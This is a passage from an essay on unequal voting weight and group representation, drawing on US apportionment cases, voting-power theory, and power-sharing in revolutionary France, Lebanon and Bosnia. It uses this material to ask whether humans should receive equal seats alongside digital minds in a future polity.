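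Some defenders of equal seats value settled communities, which newcomers would dilute. Natelson (2021), in *Defending the Constitution*, argues that the Senate improves national decisions by giving more influence to less populated places. People there, he says, are more likely to own their homes, to commit to one locality for life and to know their politicians personally. He never mentions the freedom to move, which would fit poorly with his praise for people who stay. The states don't match his description very well either. In 2024, Wyoming had the highest share of newcomers from other states and California had the lowest. Natelson's contrast is really between cities and everywhere else, and equal seats for states reflect it only loosely, since a rancher in northern California has as little influence in the Senate as a tenant in Los Angeles.

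Humans and digital-born minds would both belong to their groups for life. So even if lifelong commitment earned extra weight, and closed groups seemed to qualify best, neither group would have a better claim than the other to a heavier vote.

### Which unequal votes courts have allowed

American courts have often had to decide when a state may give some voters more power than others, and the voters in the main cases were free to move. In 1962, Alabama's legislature proposed giving each of its 67 counties one state senator. Chief Justice Warren's opinion for the Court in *Reynolds* rejected the plan with an argument about individual voters. He argued that a state couldn't let some people vote two, five or ten times while others voted once, and that electing the same number of legislators from very unequal populations has the same effect. "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres,"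 he wrote. He reasoned that all of a state's voters stand in the same relation to its legislature, so the weight of a vote may not depend on where the voter lives.

A voter in Birmingham could have moved to Lowndes County far more easily than a Californian can move to Wyoming, but the Court didn't count this in Alabama's favor. It held that diluting votes by place of residence violates the Fourteenth Amendment just as much as discriminating by race or economic status. It also thought that a majority of the people should be able to elect a majority of the legislators, and that a constitution can protect minorities without giving them control of the legislature.

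Alabama's plan looked like the U.S. Senate, which the Court left alone. The Constitution establishes the Senate, and the states that struck the bargain behind it had been independent. Counties have never been sovereign and had nothing comparable to bargain with. The Court admitted that almost three-quarters of the present states were never independent either, but said this made no difference. *The Senate*, an article in the *Journal of Law & Politics*, observes that equal seats have needed "some awkward explaining" since the courts began forbidding states to copy them. Freedom to move is not part of the explanation. If it excused unequal votes, counties would have a better claim to equal seats than states, because moving between counties is easier.

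Colorado had a better defense than Alabama, because its voters had chosen their unequal senate. In November 1962 they approved it by 305,700 votes to 172,725, and they rejected a plan to base both houses on population by an even larger margin. The unequal plan won a majority in every county, including the underweighted counties around Denver. Under it, counties with about a third of the population would elect most of the senators, and the largest gap between districts was 3.6 to 1, slightly more than the lifetime gap in the two-state example. The U.S. Supreme Court still struck the plan down in *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado* (1964). It held that the right to an equally weighted vote belongs to each individual, so a majority can't give it up for everyone. It also held that a wish to protect "insular minorities" was not enough to justify such large differences.

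Coloradans who disliked the plan could have tried to repeal it by collecting signatures equal to 8 percent of the votes in the last election for secretary of state, which would put an amendment on the ballot. The Court held that this option couldn't cure the violation. Judge Doyle, who had dissented when the lower court upheld the plan, thought the chance to start a popular movement to change the constitution was little consolation to a voter whose vote counted for less. The freedom to move to another county would presumably have been little consolation either.

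*Lucas* is a problem for anyone who thinks that agreement in advance makes unequal votes fair. Most Coloradans had actually agreed, not just hypothetically, and a dissenter could still object. A follower of Buchanan and Tullock could reply that a popular vote is far short of the unanimous agreement they had in mind, or that the voters already knew which counties they lived in and so weren't choosing under much uncertainty. The Court also doubted that voters had clearly chosen minority control, because the rival plan would have kept an unpopular system that made each Denver voter choose eight senators at once.

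The Court has been more tolerant of rules that favor a minority without defining who belongs to it. In April 1968 the school board of Roane County, West Virginia, asked voters to approve $1.83 million in bonds to build and improve schools. The bonds won 51.55 percent of the vote but failed because the state constitution required 60 percent. Under such a rule, two votes against can cancel almost three in favor. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Gordon v. Lance* (1971). The Court accepted that any departure from majority rule gives a minority disproportionate power, but it found no "independently identifiable group" that favored borrowing over other ways of raising money. By contrast, in the cases West Virginia's court had relied on, states had diluted people's votes because of where they lived or whether they owned property, no matter how they voted.

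This is more open than the freedom to move, because anyone in Roane County could join the favored side by voting no, without leaving home. Buchanan and Tullock had something close to this in mind, a rule that requires a certain share of the votes but doesn't specify whose.

A neutral rule like this would be the least offensive way to protect humans among digital minds, but it would work badly if the humans were few. If they were 1 percent of voters, they could block a law only under a rule requiring more than 99 percent to agree, and then any other 1 percent could block it too. The bargaining that Buchanan and Tullock describe would become extremely difficult. To protect the humans without giving every group of that size a veto, the rule would have to name them, which would make them the kind of identifiable group that the Court did not find in *Gordon*.

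A rule that names its groups can still be upheld. New York required a new county charter to win separate majorities among voters inside the county's cities and voters outside them. In 1972 Niagara County's city voters approved a charter by 18,220 to 14,914, but voters outside the cities rejected it by 11,594 to 10,665, so it failed despite a majority in the county as a whole. A second charter failed the same way in 1974, by 163 votes outside the cities. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the double majority in *Town of Lockport v. Citizens for Community Action at the Local Level* (1977). It asked whether the two groups had genuinely different interests and, if so, whether giving the smaller group extra power was still invidious discrimination. The groups had different things at stake because a stronger county government could take over work that towns did for their residents, while cities had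 more independence.

People in Niagara County could move between city and town, but again the Court relied instead on the difference in interests and on the kind of vote. A referendum puts one question to the voters, and a court can examine how the answer would affect each group. Legislators vote on many issues, and the groups may have no special stake in most of them. By this reasoning, a mutual veto for humans and digital minds would be easier to defend on a single question about how they share power than in a legislature that also decides many other issues.

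The freedom to move did not excuse unequal votes in Alabama or Colorado, and nothing in *Lockport* suggests that closed groups could never have a veto. But the Court compared weighting by place to weighting by race because it thought both were wrong, and a rule based on kind of mind would look more like weighting by race. In *Lockport*, the Court also found no sign that New York's rule favored city voters over town voters, or the reverse. With humans and digital minds, everyone would know from the start which group the veto was meant to protect.

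## Shared interests, permanent minorities and the weight a group needs

Primus uses his alphabetical senate to show that a defender of unequal votes must establish that the favored group has a real interest in common and some claim to be spared the ordinary risk of being outvoted. It isn't enough that the group would otherwise lose, since somebody always loses.

### Do small states have anything in common?

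Primus thinks small states fail on both counts and always have. Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, the large states at the Constitutional Convention, disagreed about trade, slavery and the western territory. Massachusetts had more in common with Connecticut, a small state, than with Virginia. States still don't divide by size. After the 2018 elections, the ten largest states had ten Democratic and ten Republican senators.

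The closest thing small states have to a shared interest is a rural one, since equal seats shift money and policy away from big cities. But Hawaii, Rhode Island, Nevada and Utah are more urban than the country as a whole, and equal seats do little for Black rural voters in Mississippi. Extra weight for rural voters also leaves other groups with less, and Primus asks why rural voters deserve it when poor voters, young voters and people whose first language isn't English don't get it.

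Dorf (2018), in *A Tentative Burkean Defense of Something Like the Senate*, agrees that nothing can justify ratios as large as the Senate's, but gives three reasons for some bonus for small states. One is that a bonus keeps large states' interests from dominating those of small states. This reason depends on the shared interests that Primus denies.

Primus argued in *Federalism and the Senate* (Take Care, 2018) that equal seats do nothing for federalism, because state governments would keep all their present powers if senators were allocated by population. Dorf replies that judges might believe otherwise, and might restrict Congress more tightly if they thought the states had lost their protection in the Senate. Primus doubts this, because he thinks Americans would reapportion the Senate only after they stopped believing that equal seats protect federalism, and that judges would have changed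 their minds too.

Dorf's remaining consideration comes from Edmund Burke, who thought that long-established practices often contain more wisdom than their critics notice. Several federations give their small units disproportionate weight. In Canada's Senate, Ontario has as many seats as the Maritime provinces together, despite having about seven times their population. The largest state has 13 times as many people per vote as the smallest in Germany's upper house, and over 15 times as many in Australia's. Dorf doubts that all these constitution-makers were blindly following custom.

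They may, however, all have faced the same kind of bargain. A small unit that can refuse to join a federation can demand extra seats as a condition of joining, whether or not the seats are fair. Primus thinks this happened in Philadelphia in 1787. Even if the pattern reflects wisdom about places, we can learn little from it about kinds of mind, which no constitution has yet had to represent.

Natelson defends fully equal representation for states. He thinks the framers balanced impartiality between persons, in the House, with impartiality between states, in the Senate. He argues that equal seats hold the country together by stopping a coalition of populous regions from oppressing the rest. He cites the Civil War as an example of what can happen when a region feels unfairly treated. But the southern states seceded even though each had two senators. Equal seats for states also don't give regions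 equal strength. The six New England states elect twelve senators, while Texas, with about twice as many people, elects two.

State legislatures offer a rough test of Natelson's fear because they have had to base their seats on population since 1964. Neil Buchanan argues in *The End of the Two-Senators-per-State Rule* that nobody has made a systematic case that cities have oppressed everyone else since then. This is weak evidence, since he relies mostly on his own impressions of a few states, but oppression on the scale Natelson predicts would be hard to miss.

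### Would humans pass the test?

Biological humans living among digital minds would have a much better claim to be an interest group than small states do. They all need food, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and software needs none of these. If the land and energy that keep humans alive could run far more digital minds, the two groups could want very different laws about land and energy. Humans who could no longer earn a living would also depend on transfer payments and property rights, which Shulman and Bostrom expect a digital supermajority to control.

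Few other subjects would unite humans. They disagree about taxes, punishment and religion, and many would find digital minds who took their side. So humans would be an interest group on only a few questions, but equal seats would give them extra weight on every question. They could use that weight to protect their food supply, but also to keep far more of the world's wealth than they needed. Primus rejects a similar use of the Senate. He sees no reason why people in Oklahoma should get more federal money per person than people in Texas.

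It is harder to judge whether humans have a special claim to protection. An interest in staying alive is about as strong as an interest can be, but the digital population would have vulnerable minorities too, such as minds that could run only on obsolete hardware. If humans held half the seats, those minds would have to share the other half with every other digital mind, and anyone who favors humans over those minds has to explain why.

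Being unable to leave a group makes any interest its members already share harder to escape, but it doesn't create a shared interest. A rancher who is tired of losing votes about grazing can sell the ranch and move to Denver, while a human who keeps losing votes about food still needs to eat.

In a 2013 blog post, *The US Senate*, Robin describes asking his constitutional law students to imagine a Senate that gives two votes to each racial or ethnic group in the census instead of to each state. Almost all of them, whatever their race, are appalled and call it undemocratic. When he replies that the Senate is already undemocratic, they say that small states need protection.

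By Primus's test, many racial minorities have a better case than small states, because they have had clearer shared interests and more reason to fear the majority. Lynn Baker and Samuel Dinkin even argue in *The Senate* that equal seats for states give racial minorities less of a voice than their numbers warrant. Perhaps the students object to a constitution that sorts citizens by race at all. The reaction in one professor's classroom is slight evidence, but it suggests that people may reject equal seats for a group even when it has a strong claim to some kind of protection.

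### How much weight voting theory would give

Suppose a group does deserve extra weight. Several mathematical results show how much weight units of different sizes should have, and each depends on assumptions about how people's opinions are related.

Lionel Penrose published the oldest of these results in 1946. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome in a council where each unit has one delegate. A citizen decides the outcome only if her vote decides her unit's vote and her unit's vote decides the council's. If n people in a unit vote independently, as if each tossed a coin, the chance that one person's vote is decisive there is about √(2/(πn)). In a unit with 100 times as many people, each voter therefore has a tenth of the chance of deciding the unit's vote, and the unit needs ten times the power in the council to make up for this. When there are many units,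 a unit's power is roughly proportional to its voting weight, so weights should rise with the square root of population. California has about 67 times Wyoming's population, so it would have about eight times Wyoming's weight in the Senate, where the two states now have equal weight.

Penrose's rule depends on people within a unit voting independently. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) shows how the best weight changes when they don't. It looks for the weights that maximize the total benefit to everyone, rather than those that equalize influence. If people care equally about the outcome, a unit's best weight is the expected number of members who agree with its delegate's vote minus the expected number who disagree. For example, if a delegate votes for a proposal that 62 percent of the country favors and 38 percent opposes, the difference is 24 percent of the population.

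Barberà and Jackson show how this surplus grows by dividing each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, while different blocks form their opinions independently. If larger countries have more blocks of the same size, many opinions cancel out, and the best weight grows roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, and larger countries have larger blocks, the best weight is proportional to population. A billion digital minds with independent opinions would resemble a country with many blocks, but if they always agreed, they would form a single block whose weight would rise in proportion to their numbers.

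With only a few units, these weights can have the same effect as equal votes. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three countries have populations of 1, 1 and 3, and everyone's opinion is independent. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, so any two countries can outvote the third, as if each had one vote. The same holds if the largest country has five people, but with seven its weight rises to 2.19 and it can outvote the other two together.

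Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Apportionment*, give small units extra weight per head for another reason. They assume that the more often people get their way, the less they value another win. Members of larger units win more often, so each gains less from another win. A unit's best weight is its population multiplied by that gain per member, so weights rise with population, but less than proportionally.

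Suppose one unit has 60 people and four others have 10 each. Everyone within a unit agrees, and the units' opinions are independent. With proportional votes, the large unit has 6 votes against a total of 4 and always wins. People in the small units get their way only when they happen to agree with it, which is half the time. If getting your way a fraction p of the time is worth ln p, one more win is worth 1/p, and the best weight for each unit is its population divided by its p. That gives 60/0.9375 = 64 for the large unit and 10/0.5625 = 17.8 for each small one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. With these weights, the large unit loses only when all four small ones oppose it, which happens one time in sixteen.

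| Large unit's votes, if each small unit has 1 | Large unit gets its way | Each small unit gets its way | Average number of people, out of 100, who get their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (proportional) | 100% | 50% | 80 |
| 3.6 (best if wins are worth less to frequent winners) | 94% | 56% | 79 |
| 1 (equal) | 69% | 69% | 69 |

Koriyama and colleagues prove in a 2012 draft of their paper that equal votes are best if society cares only about whoever gets their way least often. Equal votes give the highest average success rate when each unit counts once, whatever its population, so no other rule can raise every unit above that rate. In the example, however, 11 fewer people out of 100 get their way with equal votes than with proportional votes.

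So weighing everyone's benefit doesn't generally lead to equal votes for units of very different sizes. Equal votes follow from giving absolute priority to the worst-off, or from special cases like Barberà and Jackson's three countries. Barberà and Jackson, like Koriyama and colleagues, assume that opinions in different units are independent. That assumption fails completely if humans and digital minds are always on opposite sides.

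### Two groups that disagree about everything

If two groups disagree on every vote, the smaller one never wins under majority rule, and extra seats don't help it until it has half of all seats. A society that wanted the smaller group to win some votes, but fewer than half, would need another method, such as taking turns or drawing lots.

Let q be the first group's share of the wins, and suppose again that the value of winning is logarithmic. The total value is n₁ ln q + n₂ ln(1 − q), which is highest when n₁/q = n₂/(1 − q), or q = n₁/(n₁ + n₂). So each group should win in proportion to its numbers. If humans made up 1 percent of the population, they would win one vote in a hundred.

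A stronger preference for helping the losing side would give the smaller group more wins. Suppose the value of one more win to a group's members falls by a factor of 2^a each time the group's share of wins doubles. The best split is then q/(1 − q) = (n₁/n₂)^(1/a), and the logarithm is the case a = 1.

| Value of one more win after a group's share of wins doubles | Human share of wins if humans are 1 in 100 | Human share of wins if humans are 1 in 1,000 |
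|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of what it was (a = 1) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/4 (a = 2) | 9% | 3% |
| 1/32 (a = 5) | 29% | 20% |
| 1/1,024 (a = 10) | 39% | 33% |
| Only the worse-off group counts | 50% | 50% |

Humans get half the wins only if society looks solely at which group is doing worse, regardless of each group's size. The same principle would give a single surviving human as many wins as a billion digital minds.

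In practice the two groups would agree about some things, which weakens the case for helping the smaller one. With logarithmic value, a group of 1 in 100 should win none of the disputed votes unless the groups disagree on about 99 percent of votes or more. Below that level, the minority already gets its way so often by agreeing with the majority that the majority would lose more from further help than the minority would gain. This is hard to accept if the group keeps losing votes about whether it will eat, because counting wins gives a vote on the food supply the same weight as a vote on the national anthem.

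Barberà and Jackson's general formula avoids this by giving more weight to people who care more. If humans are 1 in 100 of the population, siding with them produces the greater total benefit whenever each human has more than 99 times as much at stake as each digital mind. This could well be true of some questions. For example, a law that let data centers take over the world's farmland might kill every human while making each digital mind run slightly faster.

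The same reasoning can justify a veto. Barberà and Jackson find that change should require more than a bare majority when people lose more from a change they oppose than they gain from one they want. If losses are g times as large as gains, the threshold is g/(g + 1) of the weighted votes. Humans with 1 percent of the weight should be able to block a change if g is more than 99. But a neutral threshold that high would also give a veto to every other group with 1 percent of the weight, and on most questions nobody has 99 times as much at stake as anyone else. High stakes are therefore a better argument for a human veto on a short list of subjects than for giving humans half the seats in a chamber that votes on everything.

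### What a persistent minority is owed

Always losing may harm a group in a way that a sum of benefits doesn't measure. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a just society must treat people as equals in a way that everyone can see. Giving everyone an equal vote normally does this. But a persistent minority in effect has no means of influencing the law, even though its members vote like everyone else. Christiano thinks they suffer the same kinds of harm as people with no vote. They can't correct for the majority's biases or feel at home in their society, and their society doesn't affirm them as equals. He concludes that a persistent minority undercuts the authority of a democratic assembly.

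Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains how persistent minorities arise. When interests cut across each other, people who lose on one issue can find different allies and win on the next. This stops working if religion, ethnicity and economic interest all divide people along the same line. The majority may sincerely be voting for what it thinks is just, without any hostility to the minority. Ten therefore doubts that persistent minorities are a special case. Their members have equal votes and rights, their position may be an accident, and other vulnerable people, such as migrants, may be treated worse.

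Humans could become a persistent minority if they and digital minds took opposite sides on energy, property and work alike. But this depends on how much digital minds disagree among themselves, which nobody knows. If they split almost evenly on most questions, even a small group of humans could often cast the deciding votes.

*Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) offers more support for unequal representation. It argues that defenders of majority rule overlook the power that comes from numbers, and that democratic equality sometimes requires formally unequal procedures, such as federalism. Christiano proposes the milder remedies of giving a persistent minority partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation, as international law does for indigenous peoples. According to Ten, he also holds that a group suffers injustice if its interests fall below some minimum threshold.

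None of these remedies requires half the seats. Christiano also warns that if a majority might violate a minority's rights, giving power to an even smaller minority is unlikely to be a reliable solution. Ten is more open to unusual institutions, including an upper house with limited powers, if they reduce serious injustice.

### Two units instead of fifty

Equal seats have very different effects in a chamber with two units than in one with fifty. The Shapley–Shubik index, a common measure of voting power, is based on every possible order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. A voter's power is the share of those orders in which her vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

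In 1997, Baker and Dinkin applied this index to Congress, using the seats assigned after the 1990 census. California had 29.7 times Rhode Island's population and 32.5 times its power in the House, but the same power in the Senate. In Congress as a whole, where a bill must pass both houses, California had 7.4 times Rhode Island's power. So the House restored some, but far from all, of the advantage California's population would have given it. The index treats every order as equally likely and so ignores parties and regional alliances, which make some coalitions much more likely than others.

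In the Senate, a state that loses one vote can look for new allies on the next. Humans and digital minds voting as blocs would have nobody else to ally with, and each could block the other, so each would have half the power. Adding a second house based on population would not change that split, even if digital minds outnumbered humans a thousand to one, because they would control that house but still need human votes in the other.

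However, that veto would be fragile. If each group had fifty seats, one human member who changed sides would give the digital minds a 51 to 49 majority. A constitution could prevent this by requiring a majority within each half, so 26 human members would have to agree.

Equal seats also wouldn't let each group win half the disagreements, because whichever group preferred the existing law would win each one. If data centers were already spreading across the countryside, the digital minds could block any new restrictions.

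Czechoslovakia had a chamber of this kind. When it became a federation in 1969, the Czech and Slovak republics each received 75 seats in a Chamber of Nations, although the Czech republic had about twice as many people. A vote in Slovakia therefore had about 1.5 times the average weight, and a Czech one about 0.75 times. The two halves voted separately on some important matters. A constitutional amendment needed three-fifths of each half, so 31 members from either republic could block it. These rules had little effect while the Communist Party controlled the legislature, but they mattered once there were free elections. In July 1992 Slovak deputies blocked the re-election of Václav Havel as president, and at the end of the year the country split in two.

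*How Much of a Problem is the Senate?* (Dorf, 2018) lists this breakup among the dangers of federations whose units are distinct ethnic or cultural groups, along with civil war in Yugoslavia and resentment in Belgium and Canada. The Chamber of Nations was only one cause of the breakup. Voters in the two republics had also chosen leaders with very different plans for the economy and the federation, and without a veto the Slovaks might have left sooner.

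People could move between the Czech and Slovak republics, but this didn't prevent the deadlock. The republics could end it by separating within months, because each already had its own territory, capital and government. Humans and digital minds who depended on the same land and power grid would find it much harder to separate.

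## Equal shares for religious and ethnic groups, fixed and chosen

Czechs and Slovaks each had a republic, and a person could move from one to the other. Other countries have divided seats or votes among groups that live side by side, so that representation depends on a person's rank, religion, ethnicity or ancestry. These arrangements are the closest precedents for giving each kind of mind equal seats.

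The designers of a power-sharing system can list the groups in the constitution and fix what each one gets. Or they can adopt a neutral rule such as proportional representation, let people form any parties they like, and share power among the parties that win votes. The political scientist Arend Lijphart calls these methods predetermination and self-determination, respectively. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary call them corporate and liberal power-sharing.

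Naming the groups gives them certainty about their seats. Leaders of a small group who are about to lay down their arms want to know how many seats it will have in twenty years, and under a neutral rule that depends on the group's future numbers. A rule that names a group can also protect it with a veto without giving the same veto to every other group of its size.

Lijphart still prefers self-determination. Ethnic loyalties shift, so a fixed list of groups goes out of date. Someone also has to decide which groups belong on the list, and what to do with people whose parents come from different groups or who want no ethnic label. He contrasts Lebanon's National Pact of 1943 and the Cypriot constitution of 1960, which fixed the groups, with Malaysia, where ethnic parties governed together in a flexible coalition. He finds that Malaysia did much better. Three countries are weak evidence, though,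 and foreign armies intervened in both Lebanon and Cyprus.

Politicians may also allocate offices to named groups even when the constitution does not. Iraq's constitution of 2005 reserves none of the top offices for a particular community, but by custom the president is a Kurd, the prime minister a Shiite and the speaker a Sunni. *Iraq's informal consociationalism and its problems* (Dodge, 2020) links these unwritten rules to exclusion and entrenched corruption. *Iraq's Constitution of 2005*, by contrast, partly blames power-sharing that was too loose and too temporary.

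Naming groups and sorting people into them are separate decisions. For example, Bosnia and Herzegovina has a fixed list of three peoples, but each person decides which one to claim.

| | What decides a person's group | Can the person switch? | Does the group's share follow its numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France, 1789** | Birth, ordination or a royal grant | Yes, into the clergy, or into the nobility for the rich | No, one vote per order |
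| **Lebanon** | The civil register, usually following the father | Yes, by conversion | No, half the seats each for Christians and Muslims |
| **Bosnia and Herzegovina** | The person's own declaration | Yes, at each election | No, five seats per people |
| **Northern Ireland** | Each Assembly member's own declaration | Now only on changing party | Seats do, but the veto doesn't |
| **New Zealand** | Māori descent, then the voter's choice of roll | Yes, for people of Māori descent | Yes |

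### One vote for each order in France

Louis XVI called the Estates-General for May 1789, the first since 1614. By tradition the clergy, the nobility and the Third Estate (everyone else) met separately and had one vote each, so the two privileged orders could outvote the Third. In December 1788 the royal council doubled the Third Estate's deputies to about 600, as many as the other two orders combined. But it did not decide whether deputies would vote individually, and if each order still had one vote, the Third Estate's extra deputies would not increase its voting power.

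That January, Emmanuel Sieyès, a priest whom the Third Estate of Paris later elected as a deputy, attacked the arrangement in *What Is the Third Estate?* He counted about 81,400 clergy and 110,000 nobles in a country of 25 or 26 million. If the total was 25.5 million, one vote per order gave a noble 77 times the average weight, a member of the clergy 104 times, and a commoner a third. Historians think Sieyès counted too few nobles, but even if there were three times as many, each would have had about 26 times the average weight, more than twice a Wyoming resident's weight in the Senate.

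The orders weren't completely closed. Membership in the clergy wasn't inherited, and a commoner could become a priest, although nobles held almost every bishopric. A rich commoner could become a noble by buying certain royal offices. The post of king's secretary cost more than 100,000 livres by the 1780s and made a family permanently noble after twenty years' service or the holder's death in office. A laborer earning a livre a day would have needed about three centuries to earn that much. Several thousand families entered the nobility during the eighteenth century, but the electoral rules of 1789 grouped people whose nobility was not yet hereditary with the Third Estate.

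Ennoblement took some of the wealthiest commoners out of the Third Estate and gave them a reason to defend privileges they had just bought. Making it easier wouldn't have satisfied Sieyès, because he objected to representing orders at all. He thought that purely personal interests do little harm in an assembly, because everyone's are different, and that an assembly exists to serve the interests all citizens share. He feared the interests that a person shares with only a few others, because those few can combine against everyone else. For Primus, a real common interest is part of the case for protecting a group, but Sieyès thought it was the best reason to give the group no seats of its own.

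The Estates met on May 5 and were stuck for six weeks because the Third Estate refused to organize itself as a separate chamber. Three parish priests joined the Third on June 13, and others followed. On June 17 the combined body declared itself the National Assembly, and two days later a narrow majority of the clergy's deputies voted to join it. Some nobles came over the next week, and on June 27 the king told the rest to do the same. The fixed groups broke down where their members had more than one loyalty. The first deputies to cross were priests, most of whom came from commoner families and shared little with their bishops.

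### Half Christian and half Muslim in Lebanon

Lebanon's civil register normally assigns each citizen to one of 18 recognized sects, usually the father's. The only national census, in 1932, found slightly more Christians than Muslims. Under the National Pact of 1943, Christians held six seats in parliament for every five that Muslims held. Muslims came to outnumber Christians, and the ratio was one of the grievances behind the civil war that began in 1975. In 1989 members of parliament met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and agreed to give Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. Parliament now has 128 seats, 64 for Christians and 64 for Muslims, including the Druze. The electoral law divides each half among sects. Maronite Christians have 34 seats, for example, and Sunnis and Shiites have 27 each.

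Nobody knows what weight this gives each voter, because Lebanon hasn't taken another census. If Christians are about a third of citizens, as estimates commonly suggest, a Christian has about 1.5 times the average weight and a Muslim 0.75 times, the same weights that Slovaks and Czechs had in their Chamber of Nations. Parity doesn't require a count, and a count could undermine it. Equal seats would therefore appeal to a polity unsure how many digital minds it contains. But without a count, as in Lebanon, people can't judge how unequal their votes are or argue from shared facts about whether the inequality has grown too large.

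Lebanese politicians argue about who can be a citizen and how many groups should share power. A Lebanese woman with a foreign husband can't pass her nationality to their children, and defenders of this rule often cite the balance between the sects. Some Christian politicians also fear a new settlement that would divide power equally among Christians, Sunnis and Shiites, cutting the Christian share from a half to a third. Recognizing uploads as a separate kind of mind would similarly cut the human share.

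A Lebanese citizen can convert and have the register changed. Some people do this for practical reasons, since each sect has its own family law. Some Sunnis with daughters and no sons have registered as Shiites because Shiite rules let daughters inherit more. But conversions don't change how many seats each sect has. Even if half the Maronites became Sunnis, there would still be 34 Maronite seats. Since 2009 people have also been able to remove their sect from the register, but every seat belongs to a sect, so it is unclear which one they could stand for.

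Everyone in a district chooses among the same lists, whatever their sect, so Muslim voters help elect Christian members where Muslims are the majority, and vice versa. In 2013 several Christian parties backed a bill under which each sect would elect only its own members, but it never took effect. Voting across groups gives candidates a reason to appeal to people of other faiths, but a reserved seat may go to someone its own community would not have picked.

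The Taif settlement helped to end a fifteen-year war, and parity is still in place more than three decades later. But the settlement described parity as temporary and promised a parliament without sectarian quotas and a senate for the religious communities, neither of which exists. Lebanon had no president from October 2022 to January 2025, partly because members of parliament kept leaving before a vote could be decisive. It is hard to know how much of this to blame on equal shares. Armed parties and foreign governments have had as much to do with Lebanon's crises, and Christians and Muslims often split among themselves.

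### Three peoples in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution is an annex to the Dayton Agreement, which ended the war there in 1995. It divides the country into two entities, the Federation and Republika Srpska, and its people into three "constituent peoples" and "Others". The upper chamber, the House of Peoples, has five Bosniaks and five Croats from the Federation and five Serbs from Republika Srpska. Both chambers must approve every law, and each people's delegates can also invoke a veto to protect its vital interests. The Presidency has one member from each people.

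Bosniaks were 50 percent of Bosnia and Herzegovina's population in 2013, Serbs 30.8 percent and Croats 15.4 percent, according to census figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025). Each people has a third of the seats, so a Croat has a weight of about 2.2, a Serb 1.1 and a Bosniak 0.67. In 1991, before the war, a Bosniak's weight under the same rule would have been 0.77. The war changed where people live even more than it changed each group's share of the national population. Serbs went from 55.5 to 81.5 percent of the population of Republika Srpska.

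Others, who were 3.7 percent of the population in 2013, have no seats. Bosniaks and Croats in Republika Srpska and Serbs in the Federation have none either, because each people's delegates must come from a particular entity. Going by the census figures, these groups together numbered roughly 390,000, including children, or 11 percent of the country.

The membership rule is very open. In the former Yugoslavia people decided their own ethnicity, and the constitution seems to assume they still do. Nobody has to speak a certain language, follow a certain religion or be accepted by others in the group. Candidates declare which people they belong to when they stand, and the declaration counts only for that election. Candidates who make no declaration give up the right to any post that requires one.

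The freedom to join a group by declaration does not help a person who can't make the declaration honestly. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, held prominent public positions but could not stand for the House of Peoples or the Presidency. Either could have qualified by declaring himself a Bosniak, a Croat or a Serb. Instead, they challenged their exclusion in the European Court of Human Rights and won, in *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009). The Court noted that they did not wish to declare themselves members of any of the three peoples, and it did not suggest that they should have.

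Voters can cross ethnic lines more easily than candidates can. A voter in the Federation may vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member of the Presidency. Bosniaks outnumber Croats there by more than three to one, so if a third of Bosniaks voted in the Croat race, they would outnumber all the Croats. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat four times between 2006 and 2022, and the main Croat party, the HDZ BiH, complained that Bosniaks had elected him. The party's candidate, Darijana Filipović, won the seat in October 2026, according to the confirmed results in Federalna's *Konačna raspodjela stranačkih mandata u državnom i entitetskim parlamentima* (2026).

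The House of Peoples often can't meet. It needs nine delegates for a quorum, including at least three from each people, so any three delegates of the same people can stop a session by staying away. They don't have to show that a vital interest is at stake. Federalna's *Blokade ili dogovor* (2026) calls blockades almost a tradition there. In the last term the SNSD, the main Serb party, repeatedly blocked sessions by having its three delegates stay away or walk out. On December 1, 2026 the assembly of Republika Srpska chose five new Serb delegates. Sarajevo Times' *Delegates Elected from the RS to the House of Peoples* (2026) reports that four went to the coalition the SNSD leads, which is enough to block sessions at will again.

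### When group seats become discrimination

In *Sejdić and Finci* the Court said that treating people in similar situations differently is discrimination unless the government can show a legitimate aim and proportionate means. It applies this test as strictly as possible when the difference in treatment is based on race or ethnicity. The Court accepted that the rules had at least one acceptable aim, restoring peace. A fragile ceasefire had just begun, and the war couldn't end unless the three peoples agreed. This could explain, but not necessarily justify, the absence of Roma and Jewish representatives from the negotiations.

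But by 2009 the country had a single army, was moving towards membership of the European Union and had promised to revise its election law. The Court agreed that Bosnia and Herzegovina might not be ready for simple majority rule and did not have to give up power-sharing. But the country could share power without excluding everyone else, so the Court held that the rules were discriminatory, by fourteen votes to three for the House of Peoples and by sixteen to one for the Presidency. Judge Bonello dissented because he thought judges in Strasbourg were too far from the danger to decide that keeping the peace no longer required these rules.

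The mediators at Dayton foresaw the problem. They reluctantly accepted ethnic seats because some of the warring parties insisted. They also gave the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law, hoping this would help phase the seats out. That hasn't happened. Vanspauwen (2025), in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina [GC]*, notes that the country still had not carried out the 2009 judgment. The same seats were filled again after the 2026 election.

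A later case tested whether freedom to move excuses such a rule. Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak living in Republika Srpska, couldn't stand for the Presidency there because its voters elect only the Serb member. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitutional court decided in 2006 that the restriction was justified for the time being. Pilav could have become eligible by moving to the Federation, but the Strasbourg court still ruled in his favor in 2016. Like the American judges in the Alabama case, it didn't think the chance to move made up for unequal political rights.

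None of these rulings was about how much each person's vote counts, but a complaint by Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist in Sarajevo, came closer. He argued that ethnic and territorial rules stopped him from voting for the candidates he preferred. A chamber of the Court agreed by six votes to one in 2023, but in June 2025 the Grand Chamber declared the case inadmissible. It found that Kovačević had insulted the Court's president and misled the judges about his ethnicity. The Sarajevo city council's website had listed him as a Croat. He asked the council to remove the entry, and six days later he sent the judges a printout with that space blank.

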